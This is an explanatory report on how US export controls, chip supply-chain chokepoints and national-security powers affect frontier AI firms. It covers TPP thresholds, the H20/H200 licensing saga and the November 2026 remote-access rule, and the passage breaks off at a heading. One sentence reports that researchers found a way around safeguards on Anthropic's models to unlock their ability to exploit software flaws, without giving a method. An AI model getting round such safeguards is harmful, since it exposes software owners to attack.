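# Export controls, supply chains and national-security powers as threats to frontier AI firms

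## What frontier AI firms depend on, and which authorities can stop them

A frontier AI firm trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Leading examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba in China. To train its models and run them for customers, such a firm needs very large numbers of specialised chips, and several stages of making those chips have no more than three suppliers. The firm also needs governments to let it buy the chips, sell its models abroad and sell them to the state. A government can refuse any of these on grounds of defence or foreign threat, under different laws from the consumer, competition and safety rules that apply to companies in general.

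### From lithography machine to AI firm

Making an AI chip begins with lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds all the machines that use it. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* describes each machine as about the size of a bus and priced at around $150 million. The machines go mostly to three chipmakers: TSMC, Samsung and Intel. EUV lithography is the clearest case of a chokepoint, a stage of production with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can stop every firm that depends on it. The supply of some other chipmaking machines is nearly as concentrated. Two American companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research, had 91% of the market for one class of tool that lays thin films on the wafer, and two Japanese companies had 96% of the market for the machines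 that coat it with light-sensitive material. Those shares come from industry data from about 2021, though Lin did not expect them to have changed much.

The machines go to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) took 72.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung, in second place, took 5.9%, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). TSMC's share covers chips of every kind, including simple ones, so it understates how much the makers of AI chips rely on the company.

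A finished processor is of little use for AI without high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough for the processor to run without long waits. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make essentially all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. The ranking can shift quickly, but no fourth supplier has appeared in the figures.

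TSMC also joins the processor to the memory, using a technique called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, or CoWoS. It sets the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which allows far denser connections than ordinary packaging. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) that four American companies, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, take 80–85% of TSMC's CoWoS output. These companies design chips and leave the manufacturing to others. According to the summary in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), Nvidia's annual report names TSMC and Samsung as foundries, the three memory makers as suppliers, and Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet as manufacturing contractors.

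A handful of cloud companies own most of the data centres that house the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. A frontier AI firm may own its chips or rent them. Google held more computing power than any other company, mainly in its own processors, called TPUs, Epoch AI found. OpenAI reportedly rents most of what it uses, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes its chips as predominantly Nvidia. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and capacity from several other companies, according to the trade outlet Forkast. Using several suppliers protects a firm against trouble at one chip designer or cloud provider, but much less against trouble further up the supply chain, because Nvidia, Google and Amazon all depend on TSMC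 and on the same three memory makers.

### How narrow each stage is

Economists compare stages like these with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which squares each supplier's market share, adds the squares and multiplies by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

A market with a single supplier scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same result, so 2,500 corresponds to four equal firms. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, worked out the index for each layer on which AI depends, with these results:

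| Stage | Suppliers | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | about 10,000 |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | China | 99% | 9,804 |
| Advanced packaging | mainly TSMC | 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | about 57% | 4,174 |
| Chip-design software | three main firms | 74% for the three | 2,030 |
| Cloud infrastructure | three main firms | 63% for the three | 1,410 |
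| Use of frontier models | about a dozen providers | 19% | about 1,150 |

The score for model use is a rough proxy for the whole market, because it comes from a single platform that routes requests to different models. The memory score has already fallen to about 3,900, based on Counterpoint's market shares for the second quarter of 2026. Neither point changes the broad pattern that AI firms compete with many rivals but buy from very few suppliers.

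Akimitsu put the concentration index for developers of frontier models at around 500 when each firm counts separately, and above 5,000 when firms are grouped by country, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese. The American and Chinese governments therefore have direct authority over almost every frontier AI firm.

When supply of an input is narrow, a firm may have to pay more for it or may lose it altogether. If the input makes up a fraction θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in its price raises the product's cost by about θ per cent. Gallium accounts for a negligible fraction of a chip's cost, so even a steep price rise hardly matters to the chip's buyer. If gallium stops arriving, however, the factory cannot make the chip at any price. Akimitsu concludes that the danger at such chokepoints lies in losing the input rather than in paying more for it. Memory is a partial exception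 because it made up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components by late 2025, in Epoch AI's estimates, so a price rise hurts as well. When a government refuses an export licence, it takes away the input itself, and even a firm with plenty of money cannot solve that simply by spending more.

### What makes a measure a national-security measure

A national-security measure is a government act that restricts, excludes or compels a firm on grounds of defence or foreign threat. An ordinary regulator applies consumer, competition, privacy, copyright or AI-safety law to firms in general. National-security measures differ from ordinary regulation in purpose, legal basis and who decides, and US export law illustrates all three differences.

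Congress placed the export-control law in the title of the federal code on war and national defence. The U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* lists, among other purposes, advising the President on "specific threats to the national security and foreign policy". Another section, the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts most export-control decisions from the general statute on how federal agencies work. That statute normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and take comments before the rule binds anyone, and it gives companies their usual route to challenge an agency in court. The exemption lets export officials act before taking comments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the chip rules the Commerce Department issued in November 2026 took effect on the day of publication, and the 60-day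 public comment period began afterwards. The President and a few cabinet departments make export-control decisions, whereas a commission or a judge usually decides consumer and competition cases.

California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, is hard to classify by purpose alone. It requires developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Those risks include a cyberattack that a model carries out with little human oversight, which is also a concern for defence ministries. SB 53 counts as ordinary regulation under the other two tests, because the legislature fixed the duties in advance for every developer above a certain size, state lawyers enforce them through the courts, and the law gives no official the power to cut a firm off from foreign customers.

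A similar concern about cyber risk can lead to a national-security measure if a different office handles it. In June 2026 an American company told senior federal officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, unlocking the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. The Commerce Department responded by restricting exports of the models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

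Governments have four main kinds of national-security measure that can hit a frontier AI firm:

- Limits on exports forbid a company to send chips, software, know-how or models to certain countries or persons without a licence.
- Exclusion from government supply keeps a firm's products out of an agency's systems and out of its contractors' work for it, the aim of the supply-chain risk designation that Anthropic confirmed receiving from the Pentagon, as MLex's *Anthropic confirms official US supply chain risk designation* reported.
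- Compelled supply or takeover obliges a firm to serve the state on the state's terms, or puts the firm under the state's control.
- Restrictions by foreign states on inputs cut off materials or parts that the firm's suppliers need, as China did when it put gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned its sale to the United States in 2024.

Export controls have the most elaborate legal framework of the four, and chip suppliers, cloud companies and AI firms all have to work within it.

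### How a US export control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A company that wants to ship an item must first check whether the regulations cover it. If they do, whether the company needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what.

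The control list assigns a number to each type of sensitive product, and the number determines which destinations require a licence. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, for example, and high-bandwidth memory has its own paragraph within that entry. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a number for certain model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, but the next administration declined to enforce the rule and, as Morrison Foerster notes, removed the entry in November 2026. A licence permits a particular transaction. BIS can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions, and the regulations also contain standing exceptions for transactions that would otherwise need one.

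BIS restricts exports to particular users through the Entity List, a register of companies and other bodies that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. A supplier needs a licence to send them items covered by the regulations, and BIS generally presumes that it will refuse one (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Export Controls Broadened with New 50 Percent Rule*). Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) counts 143 names added in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026. In September 2025 BIS also extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it soon suspended the extension.

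TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, so these controls would have little effect on them if they applied only to goods leaving the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to some goods made abroad. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* covers a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is itself such a product. Designers of advanced chips rely on American software, and foundries rely on American machines. A processor can therefore need a US licence to be shipped from Taiwan to China, even if it never enters the United States and no American company owns the factory that made it.

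The regulations also apply inside the United States. If a company there releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the country, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. For an AI firm with engineers from many countries, a control on a technology can therefore limit which employees may work with it.

The meaning of "release" is contested. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS has traditionally looked for the transfer of something like source code, and that a person who types a question into a chatbot never sees the model's code or weights. BIS took a similar view of remote access, the use of computers over a network. Mayer Brown notes that in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS held that using software in the cloud was not an export if no technology or source code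 was transferred.

BIS can also act on a single company without changing any published rule, by sending it a confidential "is informed" letter that requires a licence for a particular transaction. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was such a letter, and it required a licence before any foreign national could use the two models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that Commerce withdrew the requirement 18 days later. The legal basis was doubtful enough that a customer sued, but Anthropic had switched the models off before any court could rule.

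### The ordinary authorities

Frontier AI firms also answer to ordinary regulators. The main federal one in the United States is the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law and has studied partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. Several states have passed their own AI laws, including SB 53. The EU AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models. These regulators and laws deal mainly with how an AI firm affects its users, competitors and the public.

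They have less influence over what the firm depends on. Akimitsu argues that competition law cannot reach the stages of the supply chain with the fewest suppliers, because foreign companies or states control them. This overstates the law, since American antitrust law can apply to foreign conduct that directly harms American commerce, but it is close to right in practice. No competition ruling will produce a second maker of EUV machines, and a court in Washington cannot order China to sell gallium.

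Investors have begun to treat the government's security powers as a separate business risk. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, asked whether Anthropic's valuation of nearly $1 trillion allowed for a government willing to switch off its main product overnight. Anthropic had faced both an exclusion and an export control within about three months. However, one firm's experience in one spring does not establish a general rule, and an 18-day order may do less harm than a regulator's case that runs for years. The question is whether national-security measures threaten frontier AI firms more than ordinary regulators do.

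## Limits on selling advanced chips and on renting them out

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send its most advanced AI chips to China. For the next four years, a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore without anyone needing a licence. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 ended such unlicensed rentals for large amounts of computing power.

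### How the rules measure a chip

Export officials need a number that separates AI chips from ordinary processors. Since 2023 the main one has been total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Nvidia's H100, the chip behind many leading models of 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast, which gives the same TPP. Where two formats give different results, the higher one counts. TPP excludes the doubled speeds in some sales material, which assume the chip can skip zeros.

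TPP measures how fast a chip calculates but not how quickly it can fetch data from memory, which often limits how fast a model can answer users. BIS also uses a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a designer could split one powerful processor into several small ones that each stay under the TPP limit.

### From the first rule to the Diffusion Rule

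The first rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered chipmaking machines and parts for Chinese supercomputers as well as AI chips. A chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 on what is now called TPP and had connections to other chips running at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's best-selling A100 met both thresholds. Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but had slower connections, and sold it in China without a licence. It later made a similar version of the H100, the H800.

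BIS dropped the connection test a year later, in its revision of October 2023. From then on, any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 needed a licence, as did some weaker chips with a high performance density. The new rules covered the A800 and the H800. Nvidia designed a third chip for China, the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a chip of its density needed a licence. The H20 calculated far more slowly than the H100, but its faster memory made it good for running models that had already been trained.

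The 2023 revision also restricted Chinese companies from buying chips through subsidiaries abroad. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), suppliers have needed a licence since 17 November 2023 to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, wherever the company itself is located. Country Group D:5 lists the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

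In the Biden administration's last days, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips to almost every country. Companies from 18 close allies had easy access, arms-embargoed countries had almost none, and most other countries had a quota of about 790 million TPP each up to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Two days before that deadline, after protests from chip companies and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

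Dropping the Diffusion Rule created a gap that BIS took a year to address. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that, for the most powerful chips, the rule had moved the licence requirement for companies with Chinese parents out of the section where the 2023 revision had put it. Once BIS said that it would not enforce the new text, suppliers could argue that a Chinese company's subsidiary outside China no longer needed a licence. BIS responded on 31 May 2026 with the guidance mentioned above, which it presented as clarifying an existing duty. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, it was unclear how many chips had been exported in the meantime, and the guidance did not require data centres to stop using them.

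### The H20 and the H200

BIS handled the H20 without publishing a rule. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July Nvidia said that the government had promised to grant the licences. In August President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales to China.

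The legal basis for that payment was weak. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee for a licence application. No published regulation set out the 15% share. The arrangement mattered little, because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 and few of the chips reached China under the arrangement.

The H200, a much stronger chip, calculates as fast as the H100 and has more and faster memory. Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers, and this time BIS published the terms. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced BIS's presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 falls within both limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell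 chips do not.

The law firm Pillsbury lists the main conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. A laboratory in the United States that is free of Chinese control must test a sample from each batch. The buyer must keep the chips physically secure and screen its own customers, so that outsiders cannot use the chips over a network.

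The government also changed how it collected its share. It required H200 chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, to pass through the United States on the way to China so that it could charge a 25% tariff on them (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Because a tariff is a tax on imports, this arrangement avoided the constitutional ban on export taxes, at least in form.

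Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November 2026 that the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large Chinese internet companies had received around 10,000 each. The H200 was still legal to sell under a US licence, and AsiaOne's account points to Beijing as the obstacle.

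### Why renting escaped control

An export moves something, such as a chip or a file of source code. When a customer rents computing power, the chip stays where it is, and the customer sends in programs and data over a network and gets results back. For training an AI model, renting computing power is a close substitute for buying chips, since the customer can take away the finished model either way.

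The law treated selling advanced chips and renting them out very differently, because BIS had long held that cloud computing was not an export. Data centres could therefore give remote access to customers in countries where shipping the same chips would have required a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's position made sense when officials worried mainly about controlled software and designs, because a cloud customer who could not download them had received nothing sensitive, but with AI chips the computing itself is sensitive.

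It was also unclear whether BIS had the power to control rentals, because the Export Control Reform Act refers to exporting, re-exporting and transferring items. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS explicit authority over remote access. BIS acted in November without waiting for the bill to become law. Its new rule applies the licence requirement to the chip, based on what the chip will be used for.

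A supplier that ships chips to a data centre now needs a licence if the data centre will provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement can also apply to chips the data centre already has, because export law counts a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a "transfer (in-country)". An operator that starts serving a large Chinese customer can therefore need a licence even though no hardware has moved. The new requirement appears not to cover a data centre in the United States that buys its chips domestically, because there is no export, re-export or foreign transfer.

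### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds a new section, § 744.24, to the Export Administration Regulations. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips when three conditions hold together:

- The chips will go into a data centre, in any country, that gives direct or indirect access to computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or Country Group D:5.
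- The amount of computing power exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.
- The company making the shipment or transfer has "knowledge" of this at the time.

In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable. Officials can infer knowledge when a company has ignored warning signs, so a supplier cannot protect itself by avoiding questions. BIS expects chip exporters, data centres and foundries to investigate who their customers are and who owns those customers.

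BIS reviews licence applications case by case. It also exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what each person sees, because it judged that they do not pose the same threat to national security.

The usual exemption for small amounts of American content does not apply to the new control. Under the *de minimis* rules, a foreign-made product can be exempt from US export controls if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value, usually 25% or less. A server built abroad around a few American chips might otherwise qualify. Morrison Foerster notes that the new control still applies to covered American items after they are built into a foreign product, if there is knowledge of a prohibited use at any point in the supply chain.

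#### How much computing power 12,000,000 TPP is

To find the number of chips that reaches the threshold, divide 12,000,000 by the TPP of one chip. For the H100, 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 is about 758.3, so 758 chips stay below the threshold and 759 exceed it. The number falls with each new generation:

| Nvidia chip | Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | Bit length | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
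|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 | 759 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 16 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 201 |

The B300's high score comes from its speed with 4-bit numbers. At 16 bits it is only slightly faster than the B200. As chips improve, the rule will gradually cover smaller installations unless BIS raises the threshold.

The threshold is very low compared with a frontier training cluster. Elon Musk's company xAI opened its Colossus cluster in 2024 with about 100,000 H100s, or 1.58 billion TPP. That is more than 130 times the threshold, and the largest clusters of 2026 are several times bigger than Colossus was at its opening. A Chinese company that stayed under the threshold could not match a training run of that size.

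The threshold would be less of an obstacle to a developer that needs less computing power. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. The cluster totaled about 32 million TPP, or 2.7 times the threshold. DeepSeek reported that the run took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. On 758 chips, the number that fits under the threshold, the same work would take about 153 days if the smaller cluster were equally efficient. The threshold would have slowed the run by about three months but not prevented it.

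BIS counts "linked data centers" together, which prevents a customer from getting around the limit by renting 700 chips at each of several connected sites. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities with network connections that let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Training a single model across several sites requires that kind of connection. Sites without it could still serve a Chinese customer's users or run small experiments, with each site staying under the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the capacity that serves Chinese customers apart from the rest. It expects the method of adding up capacity to be a main subject of industry comments.

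#### When the rule took effect

The rule took effect for suppliers shipping new chips when it was published on 19 November 2026. Some press reports gave the wrong date. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) said that the rule would take effect in 90 days, and Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) said that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to obtain licences.

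The 90 days apply to data centres that were already providing more than the threshold to Chinese companies before the rule was published. To continue, they must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on their way have a conditional 30-day allowance. Companies can send comments until 19 January 2027, and BIS may then revise the rule.

Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier chip deployments for Chinese customers "significant but contestable". An operator that relied on BIS's old position on cloud computing therefore has to consider both whether it can continue and whether officials might object to what it has already done.

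#### Licences for five more countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert them to China. This requirement applies to any number of chips, whoever the data centre's customers are. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also says it will consider import restrictions and tighter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

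Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the supplier files reports on the shipments. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian or European competitor needs one. The exemption does not cover § 744.24, so an American company still needs a licence for chips it will use to serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

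The November rule also affects Chinese companies that design their own chips. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a foundry must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless the foundry can show otherwise or BIS trusts the designer. The November rule removes some ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent is headquartered. It also formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

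### A Singapore data centre with a Chinese customer

A typical hard case involves a data centre in Singapore whose customer is a local company with a Chinese parent. If the customer buys advanced chips, the supplier needs a licence for even one, because the customer's parent is Chinese. If the customer rents them, whether a licence is needed depends on the number of chips and who owns the data centre. The table assumes the chips are H100s and the data centre has no other Chinese customer.

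| Arrangement | Licence under § 744.24? | Licence for Singapore as a destination? |
|---|---|---|
| A Singapore-owned operator buys 500 chips to rent to the subsidiary | No (7.9 million TPP) | Yes |
| The same operator buys 1,000 chips | Yes (15.8 million TPP) | Yes |
| The same operator buys 500 chips for each of two linked sites | Yes | Yes |
| An American-owned operator buys 1,000 chips | Yes | No, but the supplier must report |
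| A Singapore-owned operator was already renting out 1,000 chips before 19 November 2026 | Yes, by 17 February 2027 | No, while the chips stay in place |

The subsidiary's registration in Singapore makes no difference in any row, because the rule depends on the ultimate parent. Using a reseller makes no difference either if the operator knows or should realise who the final customer is, because indirect access counts. The purpose can matter, though, since § 744.24 does not apply if the parent is an online retailer and the subsidiary uses the chips only to recommend products.

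In Japan, which is not one of the five countries, a Japanese operator could buy 500 chips for the subsidiary without a licence under either part of the rule. The old difference between buying and renting therefore remains on a small scale. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan can rent 758 H100s without anyone applying for a licence, but it cannot buy even one.

### The case for the controls and the objections to them

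BIS argues that large amounts of computing power can train and run models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage, disinformation and cyberattacks that disable their targets. Chips are also easier to control than ideas or software, because a company needs hundreds or thousands of them in one place and only a few suppliers can make them. A government that restricts shipments for these reasons will find it hard to justify leaving rentals unrestricted, and BIS calls the November rule "a logical extension of existing controls". The case for the rental rule therefore depends on whether the older controls slow the development of dangerous capabilities in China enough to outweigh their drawbacks.

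Nvidia and other suppliers object first to the lost sales. In 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put the Chinese market for AI chips at about $50 billion a year. Nvidia's licensed sales there came to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about 2% of its total revenue of $115.8 billion (台灣大紀元, *輝達營收翻倍 H200晶片斷供中國*, 2026). The company's revenue still rose 103% over the year (Tao and Chi, *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel*, 2026). Supporters of the controls can reply that Nvidia has found other buyers for almost everything it can make. Nvidia has still lost a large market, though part of that loss comes from Beijing's limits on imports.

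A second objection is that the controls help foreign rivals. Huang argued in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. The argument is that Chinese buyers who cannot get American chips will pay for the development of Chinese ones, and programmers will learn to write software for them. American suppliers may then lose customers in other countries as well. The H200 episode weakens this argument. Washington allowed the sales, but Beijing restricted them to reduce its dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies needed more computing power. This suggests that lifting a control does not automatically win the market back, but the episode does not show whether Beijing would have pushed so hard for its own chips if the United States had never imposed controls.

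The objection about shifting rules is stronger. Between October 2022 and November 2026 Nvidia designed three chips to comply with the limits, and the government later restricted each of them. Some of these changes responded to real evasion or clever redesigns. The A800 obeyed the first rule but largely defeated its purpose, and a government that never revised its limits would invite more such chips. But that does not explain the reversals. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20, and in July it promised to grant licences, although the chip had not changed. It abandoned the Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to comply, then left its position on Chinese subsidiaries unclear for a year. A supplier planning a product two or three years ahead can adapt to a strict rule more easily than to changes like these. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China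 Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, telling investors that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

The November rule adds to the concern because the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

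The rule also came days after Huang resigned. He had acknowledged an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that buys Nvidia chips and is under scrutiny over smuggling to China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to that scandal. Wiley describes the rule as long-awaited, and the House had already passed its bill on remote access, so it was not purely a reaction to the scandal. But the scandal may have affected the timing, which is hard for a company to plan for.

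Retaliation is another risk. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). China controls several materials that chipmakers need, so a dispute over Chinese access to data centres could affect American firms' own supplies.

### Chip bills in Congress

The executive branch made all the rules described so far and can loosen them as easily as it tightened them. Members of both parties in Congress are trying to limit that freedom through the annual defence bill, which often carries other measures because it passes almost every year. By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had been approved only by the Armed Services Committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

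Negotiators released a joint text on 8 December, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It contains three bills on chips, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). They began as separate proposals with different aims:

- The AI Overwatch Act, as its sponsors introduced it, would treat sales of advanced AI chips to China somewhat like arms sales, with notice to Congress and time for Congress to block them.
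- The Chip Security Act, in its original form, would require a way to verify the location of exported chips, so that suppliers and officials could detect diversion.
- The Match Act concerns the machines that make chips, and aims to bring allied countries' controls on them into line with American ones.

None of the three acts was law when the bill's text came out. The House Rules Committee was due to take up the bill on 9 December, with final votes in both chambers to follow. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays that Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days, with bipartisan support. If the AI Overwatch Act keeps its original design, a president could no longer open the Chinese market to a chip like the H200 simply by changing BIS's licensing policy, because Congress would have a chance to stop the sales first.

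## What chip controls have done to Chinese developers and to chip suppliers

Chip controls can leave a Chinese AI developer with less computing power, or make it pay more for what it gets, which can delay its models or make them weaker. There is better evidence that the controls restrict access to computing power than that they hold back models, because researchers can estimate how many chips a country has but can't observe the models that DeepSeek or Moonshot would have released without the controls.

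The controls may also affect China's armed forces and chip industry, but not always in the same way as its AI firms. A military laboratory may need only a few hundred chips and be able to get them even when commercial developers can't get enough. A shortage that slows those developers can bring new customers to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

### What Chinese developers say

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. He estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, twice as much because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice as much again because their models learned less from the same data. DeepSeek closed much of that gap within months, when it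 trained its V3 model on about 2,000 chips, but Chinese developers have continued to complain about the chip shortage.

In a December 2025 technical report, DeepSeek wrote that its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote far more to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less.

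A more specific forecast comes from Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months. The company expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely, according to unnamed people in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A longer interval means that a developer's best model is older on average. Suppose each new model is L months behind the American frontier on the day it comes out, and the next one follows T months later. If the frontier advances steadily, then:

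average lag = L + T ÷ 2

If L stays the same, raising T from 6 to 12 months increases the average lag by three months and the lag just before each new release by six. With less computing power, L would probably grow too.

Moonshot's forecast is for a complete cut-off, but the November 2026 rule on remote access still allows small rentals, and larger ones with a licence. Chinese developers also have a reason to stress the harm while BIS is taking comments on the rule.

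Moonshot's rival Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, missed its November 2026 target for releasing its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One of the unnamed people partly blamed American firms' safeguards against copying, and said the new rule could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it is unlikely to explain why Z.AI missed the November target.

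### Computing power and the gap between models

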